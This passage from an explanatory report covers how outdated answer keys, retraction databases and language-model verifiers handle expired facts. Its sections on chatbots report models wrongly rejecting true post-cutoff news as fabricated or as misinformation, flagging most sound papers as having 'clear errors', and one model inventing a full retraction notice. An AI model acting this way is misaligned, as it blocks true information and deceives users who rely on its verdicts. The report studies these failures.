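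Jiang and colleagues replied that these products understate the bias, because outdated answers can do harm only within the time-sensitive subset. For anyone who reads only the overall score, the reviewer's argument is stronger. On TriviaQA, the key lowered GPT-4o-mini's score by less than half a percentage point. But a few points can matter when two models are close. Replacing TruthfulQA's outdated answers would add 25 marks out of 817 to GPT-4o-mini's score and one to Qwen2.5-14B's, shifting the gap between them by 2.9 percentage points.

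### Ways to keep a key current

The most direct remedy is for people to keep correcting the answers. *OKBench* (2025) describes FreshQA, a fixed set of about 600 questions whose answers people regularly update, and RealTime QA, which took around 30 questions a week from news quizzes. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2025) say in *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering in LLMs* that the updates to RealTime QA have stopped because they cost too much.

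Automatic search is cheaper. Jiang and colleagues spent $49.53 on the 798 questions from Natural Questions, about six cents each. But at the accuracy they measured, a key built entirely from the retrieved answers would contain about 84 errors. A maintainer could instead use the search only to find disagreements with the old key and have a person settle them.

Another option is to put a date in the question so that the stored answer stays correct. Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested models on 144 questions from three existing sets in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*. For two of the sets, they told the models to answer as of a given year. For FreshQA, they also told the language model used for grading not to replace the stored answers with newer facts. GPT-5.4 scored highest, with 70.1%.

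The team then checked by hand the questions that GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had got wrong. Some of the errors were in the answer keys, and 86% of those came from changed knowledge. In 76% the answer had changed, and in 10% the source page no longer supported it. Dating a question only by year is also imprecise. If someone wrote a key in June 2025 and the question refers to the end of that year, an event in October can make the keyed answer wrong.

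Kim and colleagues generate questions from a database that stores a start and end date for each fact. When someone updates the database, the answers to the affected questions change automatically. Checking the dates also catches errors that an ordinary answer key would miss. On average, the models gave a correct answer with a wrong date 21.7% of the time.

Financial facts expire much faster. *LiveSearch* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) stores each question with a small program that fetches the answer from a professional data service every day. A typical question is about a company's latest closing share price. Over three days in September 2026, the answers to 76 of 109 questions (70%) changed. Someone who submitted the previous day's key would have failed 66 questions on the second day and 68 on the third. Four answers from the first day were wrong on the second and right again on the third,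 so a maintainer shouldn't assume that an expired value will stay wrong. Fetching answers this way works only where somebody else keeps a reliable database up to date.

Other benchmarks replace the questions. *LiveNewsBench* (2026) tests models only on news from the previous two months. The plan for *EvoBrowseComp* (2026) is to replace its questions only once a year, because they are expensive to produce and there are few suitable new facts. Maintainers who keep their questions can save effort by checking those with the fastest-changing answers most often. *How often do Answers Change?* (2026) labels questions by how long their answers should last.

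### What a new key does to old scores

Updating an answer key makes scores from different years harder to compare. On the time-sensitive part of Natural Questions, GPT-4o-mini scores 23.93% with the original key and 36.97% with the answers retrieved in 2025. The model's answers are the same, so the 13-point gain comes entirely from the new key. On BoolQ, the same change lowers Llama 3.1 8B's score from 70.00% to 57.56%. A reader comparing a 2024 score with one from an updated test could mistake either change for a difference between models.

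Developers who kept the old answers can mark them again with the new key. This is fair only for questions that state a date, since a model from 2023 could not have known who would win an election in 2025. New questions may also be easier or harder than the old ones, so Lai and Huang recommend running new models on the old set as well and reporting the two results separately.

Wang and colleagues save each day's key permanently and rank models only on the same questions and the same date. They also track individual questions, because a model's total can stay the same while many of its results change. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 57 out of 85 on both 14 and 16 September, but 11 questions went from right to wrong and 11 from wrong to right. Six of the 11 new errors were on questions whose correct answer hadn't changed, so a changing key can't explain them.

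Keeping the old answers next to the new ones makes errors easier to interpret. *ViAdminShift* (2026), a test about Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform, stores the answers from before the reform, so a tester can tell whether a model's wrong answer is outdated or was never right. It also includes administrative units that the reform did not change, so a tester can check whether the model makes mistakes about those too.

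## Language models as judges of retracted papers and new results

Some developers ask a language model whether a statement is true instead of using an answer key. A model that cannot search the web is a fixed knowledge verifier. Its knowledge base is its training data, and its knowledge cutoff is the date of the snapshot. Unlike an answer key, it has no entries to look up, and it can give different verdicts on the same question.

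Training data probably include many retracted papers. Gracia searched peS2o, a public collection of scientific papers for training language models, for 38,422 papers that journals had retracted before December 2022. peS2o contained about 12,200 of them, and had no mention of the retraction for 79% of those. (Gracia co-founded a company that develops knowledge tools for businesses, so has an interest in such findings, but the data are public.) Models also learn from news and other web pages, which cover the most notorious retractions at length. A model could therefore have been trained on reports of a retraction and still fail to connect them with the paper.

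### 6,510 reports without a warning

Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025), in *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, looked for this problem in papers whose faults should have been easy to learn about. They ranked more than 56,000 retracted or disputed papers, mainly by how often news sites and Wikipedia mentioned them, and kept 217 from the top of the list. Journals had retracted most of these and had corrected or published warnings about many of the rest. In September 2024 they gave GPT-4o-mini, a small ChatGPT model, each paper's title and abstract and asked it to grade the research from 1* to 4* by the criteria of the UK's national research assessment. They submitted each request 30 times, producing 6,510 reports.

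None of the reports mentioned a retraction or correction, or the fault that led to one. On average, 73% of the papers scored 3* ("internationally excellent") or better. The knowledge cutoff explains little of this, because only eight of the papers drew their first serious criticism after it.

For two other papers, the team mistakenly submitted the retraction notice instead of the abstract. These averaged 1.01* and 1.13*. The model may have marked them down because the notice showed they were retracted, but a notice contains no research, so any grader might have given it the lowest mark.

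Grading a paper is different from judging whether its findings are true, so the team also extracted 61 claims from retracted papers and asked the model ten times whether each was true. The team left out papers retracted only for duplicate publication or ethical violations.

| GPT-4o-mini's verdict on the claim | Share of 610 answers |
|---|---:|
| True or probably true | 43.8% |
| Consistent with research | 9.5% |
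| Partly true | 13.0% |
| Controversial or uncertain | 11.0% |
| Not established or not supported | 21.6% |
| False | 1.1% |

A claim from a retracted paper can still be true, so a favourable answer is not always a false pass. The model gave at least one false pass, though. It accepted that *Acinonyx kurteni* is the earliest known cheetah species, but the only fossil of it is a forgery, and the paper was retracted in 2012.

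The model's answers were more cautious about some public controversies. For five of the claims, all ten answers expressed doubt, and three of those claims concerned ivermectin, masks or vaccination against COVID-19. Thelwall and colleagues suggest that the model's training data covered these subjects extensively or that OpenAI had added safeguards for them. Similarly, human authors usually acknowledge the retraction of Wakefield's vaccine paper but rarely that of an obscure trial.

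### Asking whether a paper was retracted

The model might have been able to identify the retracted papers without factoring the retractions into its grades. Thelwall (2026) therefore asked models directly whether papers had been retracted, in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* The test used 161 papers from the same set, all retracted before October 2023, and three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without web access. The models' knowledge cutoffs were at least nine months later.

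GPT OSS 120B recognised 29 of the retractions (18%), Gemma 3 27B recognised 25 (16%) and DeepSeek R1 70B recognised 19 (12%). These were some of the best publicised retractions in science, so the rates for ordinary retracted papers are presumably lower.

Polling all three models would not have helped much. Between them, they identified 36 of the retracted papers (22%). They would have identified about 63 if their answers had been independent, but they tended to identify the same few, probably because their training data overlapped.

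Even correct answers often came with wrong explanations. For *Nature*'s retracted superconductor paper, Gemma 3's explanation was fabricated data and results that others could not reproduce. The journal's notice gave other reasons, including doubts about where the materials came from and how the team had processed its measurements. When the answer was that a paper had not been retracted, the explanation was often that the title and abstract did not mention a retraction. This applies the closed-world rule to the wrong text, because authors write an abstract before anyone has a reason to withdraw the paper.

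Gracia found a similar gap in five other models' knowledge of European Union law. The test used 59 passages that the EU had officially corrected. When the models saw the old and new wording side by side, they picked the correct one 53% of the time, close to chance. When each version was dated and labelled as the original or the correction, the figure rose to 93%, and the four larger models were right at least 99% of the time. The models could use information about a text's status when given it, but they had not retained it from training.

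### How often a retraction flag is right

A filter that blocks retracted papers also needs to let valid ones through. Thelwall asked the same three models about 34,070 valid papers from eight journals of the publisher MDPI. When the models had the full texts, nearly half of their responses were missing or in the wrong format, and 55 of the usable answers (0.11%) wrongly called a paper retracted. In one of these, the model wrote a complete retraction notice and invented everything in it except the article's title, including a list of earlier papers that the article had supposedly copied and the sign-off of an editor-in-chief.

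An error rate of 0.11% sounds negligible, but retracted papers are rarer still. If a share $p$ of papers are retracted, the model recognises a share $r$ of those, and it wrongly flags a share $f$ of the others, then

$$P(\text{retracted} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{r\,p}{r\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

Schneider and colleagues' figure of 4 retractions in 10,000 papers gives $p = 0.0004$. With $r = 0.18$ and $f = 0.0011$, a million papers would divide like this:

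| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Retracted | 72 | 328 | 400 |
| Valid | 1,100 | 998,500 | 999,600 |

Only 72 of the 1,172 flags (about 6%) are correct. The absence of a flag is hardly more informative, since it lowers the chance that a paper is retracted from 4 to 3.3 in 10,000.

This estimate depends on several assumptions. The 18% comes from a test with titles and abstracts, and the 0.11% from one with full texts. With titles and abstracts alone, the models made 28 false claims in 48,831 answers, or 0.06%, and at that rate a flag would be right about 11% of the time. The 18% is also the score of the best model, GPT OSS, on famous papers, while the 0.11% is an average across models. That average understates GPT OSS's rate of false claims, because it made 40 of the 55. The false alarm rate might also differ for valid papers from other publishers.

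The share of papers that are retracted has the most effect on how many flags are right. If it were 20 in 10,000 instead of 4, about a quarter of the flags would be right. On a reading list where 5% of the papers were retracted, 90% of the flags would be right by the same formula.

That last figure is too optimistic, because models raise more false alarms when the subject is suspicious. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes a test of 21 chatbots by Konradin Metze and colleagues. Their list contained 50 retracted papers by Joachim Boldt, the German researcher with the most retractions, 50 of his valid papers, and 32 by other people named J. Boldt. On average the chatbots found fewer than half of the retracted papers. They also wrongly flagged almost 18% of Boldt's valid papers and about 4.5% of those by his namesakes.

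Both error rates are far above 0.11%, which suggests that the chatbots treated the name as evidence. On Boldt's own 100 papers, they would have made about 9 false flags and at most 25 correct ones, so roughly a quarter or more of their flags would have been wrong, even though half the papers were retracted.

Three months later, the team retested seven of the chatbots, which this time sometimes described a paper as "worth double-checking" or as probably retracted. Metze told Retraction Watch that such hedging is useless in practice. It doesn't save an author from having to check the references, but a filter could treat it as an undecided verdict and send the paper to a person.

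### "Clear errors" in most published papers

Thelwall wondered whether the models had falsely described papers as retracted because they had spotted real faults in them. To test this, Thelwall gave the models the full texts and asked whether each paper contained "clear errors" in its research methods, instructing them not to mention anything they were unsure about.

Gemma 3 reported clear errors in 97% to 100% of its answers for every journal. GPT OSS did so for 58% of papers in *Humanities* and 95% in *Sustainability*, and DeepSeek R1 ranged from 58% to 86%. The rate varied much more by model than by journal. Thelwall checked a selection of the reported errors and found that some were not errors and others were trivial, such as a missing decimal point. Only two of the 30 papers checked had a plausible serious problem, and both problems were too complex to settle.

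A filter that blocked every paper with a reported error would block most of the literature, including many sound findings. Outdated facts would not cause these false blocks, so a newly trained model could make them just as easily.

### Chatbots and research tools that search

A tool with web access could look up the retraction notice. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026) tested nine free tools between June and September 2025 on 15 retracted papers, the ten most cited and five very recent ones. For each paper, they asked the tools for an overview of its topic, a list of relevant articles and a summary of the paper. They then asked whether it had been retracted and why.

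| Tool | All five answers right, of 15 papers | Retracted paper in overview or list without warning, of 15 |
|---|---:|---:|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Claude | 7 | 6 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 |

The scoring was strict and counted an answer as wrong if it called a paper "controversial" without mentioning the retraction. A low number in the last column does not prove that a tool identified the retractions, because it may not have found the papers.

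The three tools that did worst are products made for researchers. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that several of them rely on their own databases, which are not regularly synchronised with outside records of retractions. If so, these tools search an old snapshot, much like an enrichment tool with a saved copy of the Gene Ontology. Consensus also changed its rating about a quarter of the time when the team asked it the same question twice.

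A test by journalists supports the explanation about databases. Gu, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm*, had found that ChatGPT used retracted papers on cancer imaging to answer questions. MIT Technology Review's *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (2025) reports that, for questions based on 21 papers, the answers referred to retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in only three. Labenbacher and colleagues attribute a much higher rate, more than 70% of prompts, to the same research.

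MIT Technology Review then used the 21 papers to test four research tools in June 2025. Elicit cited 5 of them, Perplexity 11, Ai2 ScholarQA 17 and Consensus 18, all without a warning. Consensus afterwards added retraction data from publishers, data aggregators and Retraction Watch, and in August it cited only 5. The company may have changed other things in those two months, but the size of the drop shows that a tool can improve a great deal without a better language model.

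*Dead Science Walking* (below) cites a 2025 study of stem-cell research in which Yao and colleagues found that ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Grok had used 84 of 93 retracted articles in their answers.

All these tests used models from 2025 or earlier. ChatGPT 5, the newest OpenAI model in the comparison, did better than ChatGPT 4, so current models may well do better still, especially when they search.

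### A score for the use of retracted papers

Developers tend to improve what benchmarks measure. Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, proposes a "retraction-aware score" for AI systems that do scientific research:

$$R_a = 1 - \frac{\text{number of retracted papers cited as support without a warning}}{\max(1,\ \text{number of citations that support a claim})}$$

Suppose an answer has 20 supporting citations. Three are to retracted papers, and the answer warns the reader about one of them. The score is $1 - 2/20$, or 0.90. A citation that only describes the history of a retraction does not count against the system, so an article about scientific fraud can cite Wakefield without a penalty.

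Chauhan estimates that a tool which cites papers broadly would often score about 0.998 without checking for retractions. The score is therefore informative only when the test questions cover subjects with many retractions.

The formula also misses some retracted findings. An answer without citations has a numerator of 0 and a denominator of 1, so it gets a perfect score even if it repeats a retracted finding. A model that called *Acinonyx kurteni* the earliest cheetah and cited nothing would score 1. An answer that cited the 2014 fertility review would also score 1, because it would be citing the review and not the retracted trial the review includes.

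The score also doesn't reflect whether findings have been superseded. Chauhan gives the example of ego depletion, the theory that people's self-control runs down as they use it. A large replication in 2016 found little support for it, but a system that retrieved only the earlier papers would find consistently positive results. It could cite dozens of those papers, none of them retracted, and still score 1. Chauhan proposes a separate database of failed replications and negative results that AI systems can search.

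### Models that denied real events

Retracted papers can show whether a verifier passes claims it should no longer accept, and recent events can show whether it blocks claims that are true. ChatGPT's denial that the United States had captured Maduro went further than the short answer quoted at the beginning. According to Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*, ChatGPT answered *Wired* that the question was probably "a mix-up with real events" and attributed it to sensational headlines and social media misinformation. Perplexity also answered that such claims probably came from misinformation. Both tools rejected a true statement and gave the user a reason to distrust anyone who repeated it.

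*AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2026) rejects *Wired*'s explanation that the knowledge cutoff (September 2024 for that version of ChatGPT) was to blame. CJR's researchers asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, two days after the raid, and got the right answer because it searched the web. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days.

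The more immediate fault was that ChatGPT had not searched when *Wired* asked. Searching takes time and money, so chatbots use automatic rules to decide when a question needs it. A model that relies on its training data may not run a search, because those data show a president in office and no sign of an invasion. Perplexity's spokesman said its error occurred because the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and given it less computing power, so the most surprising news was the least likely to be checked properly.

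### Whether models know where their knowledge ends

A model without search could avoid these errors by answering that the event may be too recent for it to know, and some models do this. *LLMLagBench* (2025) asked models about events from different periods and reports how often they declined to answer questions about events after their knowledge ran out. Gemini 2.5 Flash declined 99% of the time and Gemma 3 4B only 13%.

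*CANDY* (2025) tested language models as fact-checkers of Chinese misinformation and found that they acknowledged their knowledge cutoff less than 30% of the time on average. One model, Yi-large, did so more than 95% of the time, so developers can evidently train models to do this.

Models have more trouble judging exactly what they know. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) compared models' accuracy on financial facts with their claims to know them. Llama 3.3 70B was no better than chance on facts from after the second quarter of 2021, yet it still claimed to know facts from the next seven quarters. GPT-5 instead underestimated its knowledge, answering 76% of the questions correctly but claiming to know only 38% of the facts. A filter that blocked a claim only when the model said it knew better would therefore block some true claims and miss some false ones that the model could have caught.

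### True claims from after the cutoff

Controlled tests are a better guide to how often models reject the truth than news stories about chatbots, which tend to cover spectacular errors. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini 40 true claims about events after its cutoff and 240 false claims about the same events, written by another model. GPT-4o-mini rated how believable each claim was from 1 to 7, in the role of various American adults.

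The true claims averaged 4.03, almost exactly the middle of the scale, and the false ones 3.25. A filter that passed only claims rated 5 or more would presumably have blocked many true ones. When 749 real American adults rated claims from the same set, the true ones averaged about 5.1.

Guo and colleagues also gave the model a briefing on persuasion strategies common in misinformation, such as appeals to fear, with a reminder that a claim can use them and still be true. With this briefing, the average for true claims rose to 4.69 and the average for false ones fell to 2.63. In a repeat with Gemini 2.5 Flash, however, the briefing without the reminder lowered the average for true claims from 5.26 to 4.82 and did not lower the average for false ones. Teaching a model to be suspicious can thus increase its false blocks without reducing its false passes.

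More recent models have the same difficulty. In *One Fabrication Is Enough*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) gave four current models short news passages from after the models' cutoffs, one at a time and with the date, and asked whether each passage was fabricated.

| Model | Genuine passages called fabricated |
|---|---:|
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 20% |
| GPT-5.6 | 42% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 53% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% |

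The models flagged 98% of the fabricated passages, but on average they also flagged 46% of the real news as fabricated. Although their verdicts were better than guesses, a filter based on them would discard nearly half of the real news.

The wording of the task probably contributed. Before the experiment, Zhang and Stadie asked the models about 20 events of 2026 to make sure they had no knowledge of them, and every model answered "unknown" each time. The models could therefore say they didn't know when a question allowed it, but when they were asked whether a passage was fabricated, many of the same gaps in their knowledge led them to say that it was.

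Studies that report only overall accuracy can hide this. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) found that GPT-4o correctly judged 80% of fact-checked claims from after its cutoff and 73% of older ones. The gap was larger for GPT-3.5, at 80% and 66%. *RealFactBench* (2025) instead found that accuracy fell sharply on recent claims.

The mix of claims may partly explain the difference. Fact-checkers mostly pick statements they suspect are false. If 85 of 100 recent claims are false, a model that rejects everything unfamiliar scores 85% even though it rejects all 15 true claims. A tester has to report accuracy on true and false claims separately to show whether a model can judge new ones.

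### Looking up a theorem and checking its proof

Checking new mathematics, unlike checking news, requires no information about events after the cutoff. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. Matemáticas y sus fronteras describes the result in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026).

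The problem concerns a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space $H$, the standard infinite-dimensional counterpart of ordinary geometric space. A bounded linear operator $T$ transforms the vectors of this space in a linear way and never stretches one by more than some fixed factor. A subspace $M$ is invariant if $T$ keeps every vector of $M$ inside $M$. The zero subspace and the whole space always are, so mathematicians asked whether every operator has another one that is closed, meaning that it contains all its limit points:

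$$\text{for every } T \text{ there is a closed } M \text{ with } \{0\} \neq M \neq H \text{ and } T(M) \subseteq M$$

The answer is yes in a complex space of finite dimension two or more, because every matrix there has an eigenvector, a vector that it only rescales, and the multiples of that vector form an invariant line. The new paper proves that the answer for $H$ is no by building an operator that has no such subspace.

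Suppose a verifier uses an encyclopedia snapshot from November 2026, which correctly lists the problem as open. A text from mid-December contains two claims about the problem.

| Claim | Snapshot | Closed-world filter | Open-world filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some bounded operator on $H$ has no nontrivial closed invariant subspace | has nothing | **false block** | pass |
| The invariant subspace problem has been settled | contradicts | **false block** | **false block** |

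The open-world filter passes the theorem but blocks the claim that someone has proved it. A language model with a training cutoff before the proof could make much the same error. Doubting the claim would even be reasonable, since most announced solutions to famous problems have turned out to be wrong.

A proof checker, a program such as Lean, instead accepts a proof only if each step follows from axioms, definitions and earlier steps by fixed rules of logic. For example, to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, we can write the numbers as $2m$ and $2n$ and their sum as $2(m+n)$. The checker confirms that the rules of arithmetic allow this step, rather than looking up the result in a list. A formal version of the counterexample passed such checkers, and they would have accepted it even if an encyclopedia still listed the problem as open.

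A proof checker is a fixed verifier whose rules don't need to change, because new theorems follow from the same axioms as old ones. A list of known theorems, however, becomes incomplete whenever someone proves a new one.

### What a proof checker leaves unchecked

The program confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement it was given, but not that this statement means what the author says it means. For example, if a formal version of the invariant subspace problem left out "infinite-dimensional", the task would become trivial. It would allow a one-dimensional space, whose only subspaces are zero and itself, so every operator on that space would count as a counterexample.

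If the formal version left out "complex" as well, a quarter turn of the ordinary plane would also be a counterexample, because it moves every line through the origin to a different line. If it replaced "Hilbert space" with the broader term "Banach space", a counterexample would be hard to find but not new, since Per Enflo and Charles Read built them decades ago. A proof checker would accept a correct proof of any of these statements, but none of them would settle the original problem.

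A mathematician therefore has to read the formal statement and the definitions behind it, which is usually far less work than checking the proof and doesn't require trusting the author. Anthropic's researchers separately confirmed the argument. The remaining risk is an error in the checker's own code, and that risk is smaller when a proof passes more than one checker.

Most empirical claims have no equivalent test, because some of the evidence for them is not in the paper. Software could confirm that the conclusions of Matsuyama's omega-3 trial follow from its data, but it would not detect the fault, which was in the data. Correct arithmetic is weak evidence that a result is sound, since the VITALITY team could reproduce nearly all the published meta-analyses with the retracted trials still in them.

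A checker can test some practical claims by, for example, running a program to see whether it works. Other claims need laboratory tests, as Rembeza and Engqvist's enzyme labels did. Asking a language model to look for faults in ordinary prose does not replace either kind of test. The models that found "clear errors" in most MDPI papers lacked the exact rule for a valid step that a proof checker has.

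To check a claim such as Maduro's capture, a verifier has to consult a report written after the event, because it cannot work out the answer from older facts.

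## How a system can learn that a stored fact has expired

A verifier could search for later reports about every claim, but it would then no longer be fixed. It takes less work to keep the stored facts and watch for signs that particular ones have expired. The sign may be a retraction or other outside notice, a change in another stored fact on which this one depends, or a review date that has passed. It can also be a sign if many unrelated people submit a claim that the verifier keeps blocking.

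| Signal | Retracted finding | Superseded finding | Entirely new finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside notice | caught, if the notice arrives | caught only where someone labels replaced work | missed |
| Dependency record | passed on to recorded conclusions | passed on once someone withdraws the old finding | missed |
| Review date | caught at the next review | caught at the next review | caught only if it bears on a stored fact |
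| Cluster of rejected claims | rarely caught | caught if many people report the change | caught if many people report it |

### How a retraction reaches a checker

A publisher that retracts a paper should publish a retraction notice and send a record to Crossref, the non-profit that registers DOIs for publishers, stating that the notice retracts the paper. PubMed labels the paper "Retracted Publication", and curators add it to the Retraction Watch database with the reasons for the retraction. Other tools then query these lists. For example, the reference manager Zotero warns users about retracted papers in their libraries, and RetractionBot flags retracted papers cited on Wikipedia.

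Licensing restrictions can break this chain. Schneider and colleagues reported in 2021 that scite, a start-up whose software checks the reference lists of submitted manuscripts, expected to lose the Retraction Watch data because of such restrictions. Crossref removed this obstacle in September 2023. According to Tesseract Academy's *Science has no Shepard's* (2026), Crossref bought the database for $175,000 plus $120,000 a year and made it openly available.

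### Lists that disagree

In *Assessing the Agreement in Retraction Indexing Across 4 Multidisciplinary Sources*, Schneider, Lee and colleagues (2023) combined the retraction lists of Crossref, Retraction Watch and the citation indexes Scopus and Web of Science. Of the 49,924 publications that at least one source had flagged as retracted, all four had flagged only 1,593 (3%).

Much of this gap comes from differences in coverage rather than error, because an index can't flag a paper it doesn't cover. The more worrying finding is that one source had flagged 10,512 publications (21%) that another had not. Scopus had no flag on 32% of the listed publications it covered, compared with 7% for Crossref and 4% for Web of Science. *Analyzing the Consistency of Retraction Indexing* also compared only what each database covers and found low agreement among 11 databases.

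Some of the unflagged items had not been retracted, however. Schneider's team examined 201 of the listed items by hand and found that only 115 were retracted publications. Another 59 were retraction notices, which are valid documents listed by mistake. Si, Salami and Schneider (2025), in *Analyzing the Consistency of Retraction Phrases Among Different Journals in Crossref Data*, warn that many of the 9,937 items listed as retracted only by Crossref are probably not retracted. Many other databases use Crossref's data and can repeat its mistakes.

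In August 2026, Tesseract Academy found that Crossref's own records and the Retraction Watch database agreed on 72% of the papers that either listed. Crossref's records included 20,458 papers missing from Retraction Watch and lacked 1,798 that Retraction Watch listed. When the comparison also included OpenAlex, a free index of research, and Europe PMC, which mainly covers the life sciences, all four agreed on only 19%. Much of the disagreement came from OpenAlex, which marked about 95% of retraction notices as retracted research.

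One of those was *Nature*'s notice about the lutetium superconductor paper. A filter that discarded everything OpenAlex marked as retracted would rightly remove the paper, but it would also remove the notice. Under the closed-world rule, it could then block the true claim that *Nature* had retracted the paper. OpenAlex rarely makes the opposite mistake of failing to flag a retracted paper. Of 20,779 retracted papers that Tesseract Academy looked up there, only 22 had no flag.

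The lists also contain errors about the papers themselves. Sebo and Sebo (2025), in *Assessing database accuracy for article retractions*, compared three databases with the journals' own pages for 35 retracted articles from general medical journals. Retraction Watch had errors in 16 of the 35 records, Web of Science in one and PubMed in none. The Retraction Watch errors concerned publication years, article types, authors' names and one country, so they could cause a tool that matches papers by author and year to miss one, but would not affect a tool that matches by DOI. Although PubMed had no errors, it listed only 25 of the retractions, compared with 32 in Retraction Watch, so a filter that relied on PubMed alone would have missed ten.

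It is safer for an owner to treat a flag in any list as a reason to read the notice. Acting only on flags that appear in every list would miss many retractions, and deleting every flagged paper would lose valid documents. Reading the notices should be manageable for most knowledge bases, since the owner has to check only the flagged papers that the knowledge base uses.

Reading the notice also protects against false flags. Crossref's rules allow 12 values for the type of update, but Tesseract Academy found 34 in its live index, including "retration" and "this_is_some_update_23", which was test data. The invalid values affected fewer than one record in a thousand, but they show that Crossref did not always check what publishers sent. Someone who gained access to a publisher's account could perhaps mark a sound paper as retracted, and other databases might copy the flag. A filter that acted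 on the flag automatically would stop accepting claims that depend on the paper.

### What NISO asks publishers to do

NISO's recommendations would fix several of these faults. NISO recommends that publishers put "RETRACTED:" before the paper's title, with the colon to distinguish the label from titles such as "Retracted Teeth". They should also watermark the PDF and put the retraction date on its first page, so that newly downloaded copies include the warning. The retraction notice should be free to read, and the notice and the paper should link to each other. Publishers should also send the change in machine-readable form to every database that received the original paper.

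NISO also asks publishers, where feasible, to inform the people responsible for work that relies heavily on the retracted paper, such as a meta-analysis that includes its data. Those people then decide what to do, and the trial by Avenell and colleagues suggests that few would publish a correction.

The recommendations are voluntary, and some notices will remain incomplete even if publishers follow them. For example, a publisher may need a university's consent before stating that an author committed misconduct. NISO warns that people and machines may assume a concern doesn't exist if its label is missing. The language models that Shah and colleagues tested on internet standards made much the same mistake.

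Superseded findings need a separate system, such as the "Obsoleted by" labels on internet standards. Lawyers have had one since 1873, when Frank Shepard began printing gummed labels for them to paste into their books. Each label listed the later cases that had cited a decision and used codes to mark those that had overruled or criticised it. Lawyers now look up this information electronically. Medicine has no equivalent label for a trial that a later trial has contradicted.

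### Storing the reasons for each belief

A notice identifies a paper, but the verifier may have stored only a conclusion several steps away from it. In 1979 the computer scientist Jon Doyle described a program, called a truth maintenance system, that could follow those steps. It stores the reasons for each belief and works out which beliefs still have a reason, but it cannot find out what is true. Doyle (1983) later described "reason maintenance" as a less deceptive name.

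These reasons are called justifications. Each has a list $I$ of beliefs that the system must currently hold and a list $O$, often empty, of beliefs that it must not hold. A belief that the system holds is "in", and any other is "out":

$$b \text{ is in} \iff b \text{ has a justification } (I, O) \text{ with all of } I \text{ in and all of } O \text{ out}$$

"Out" means only that the system has no current reason to hold the belief. To treat $b$ as false, the system would need a separate belief, "not $b$", with its own justification. This distinction suits retractions, which withdraw a claim without denying it.

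Suppose a knowledge base contains the three hypothetical heart drug trials from the discussion of meta-analyses. Trials A and B found little benefit and trial C found a large one. A guideline relies on the meta-analysis of all three, and a filter rule relies on the guideline.

| Belief | Justification | Before the retraction | After it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial C's results are usable | the published report, unless it is retracted | in | out |
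| The drug prevents heart attacks | trials A, B and C together | in | out |
| Doctors should offer the drug to high-risk patients | the drug prevents heart attacks | in | out |
| The filter should block claims that the benefit is unproven | the guideline's advice | in | out |
| The drug can harm the kidneys | trial C, or separately a hospital registry | in | in |

When the journal retracts trial C, the owner adds one belief, "trial C is retracted". The program marks the trial's results as out, then the meta-analysis, the guideline's advice and the filter rule, since each has lost its only justification. The warning about kidneys stays in because the registry supports it without trial C.

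Someone still has to redo the meta-analysis. Trials A and B alone do not show a benefit, so the filter correctly dropped its rule. But most conclusions in the VITALITY project held up without the retracted trials, so a well-designed system would queue the dropped conclusion for recalculation. If it held up, the owner could enter it again with the remaining trials as its justification.

The program also has to reject circular support. Suppose a textbook recommends the drug because the guideline does, and the guideline's next edition cites the textbook. After the retraction, each would still justify the other, and both would stay in. Doyle's system avoids this by requiring every chain of reasons to end in something that doesn't depend on the conclusion, such as a trial's data. This works only if the links are recorded. If the hospital registry had copied its kidney data from trial C without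 saying so, the warning would stay in with no independent support.

### When nobody recorded the link

Suppose the person who entered the guideline's advice had not recorded that it came from the meta-analysis. The program would treat the advice as a starting assumption that needs no support. After the retraction, it would withdraw the trial and the meta-analysis but keep the advice and the filter rule. The filter would go on blocking the claim that the benefit is unproven, even though that claim is now correct. Having seen the program withdraw other conclusions, the filter's owner might well think it had withdrawn everything the retraction affected.

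Real guidelines have similar problems. Schneider and colleagues (2021) describe a fraudulent trial which claimed that two blood pressure drugs worked better together than either did alone. Between 2003 and 2009, the combination put hundreds of thousands of people at risk of life-threatening side effects. *The Lancet* retracted the trial in 2009, but a Cochrane review used its data in 2014 without mentioning the retraction, and British and Australian guidelines drew on the review. To trace the problem to the guidelines, a program would have needed a record that the review used the trial and that the guidelines used the review.

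Indexes already record citations, which can partly substitute for recorded justifications. Tesseract Academy found 42,784 works that cited at least one of 391 heavily cited retracted papers after the retraction. Such a list is a good place to start looking, but many citations are incidental or critical, so a truth maintenance system that treated every citation as a justification would withdraw many sound conclusions.

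Software can sometimes identify probable missing links. Goudey and colleagues propose treating protein and gene databases as one network that connects entries if one led to the other, one took its annotation from the other, or the two are similar. If a new entry closely resembles an older one and has the same unusual label, the label may well be a copy. A curator who corrects the older entry would then know to check the newer one.

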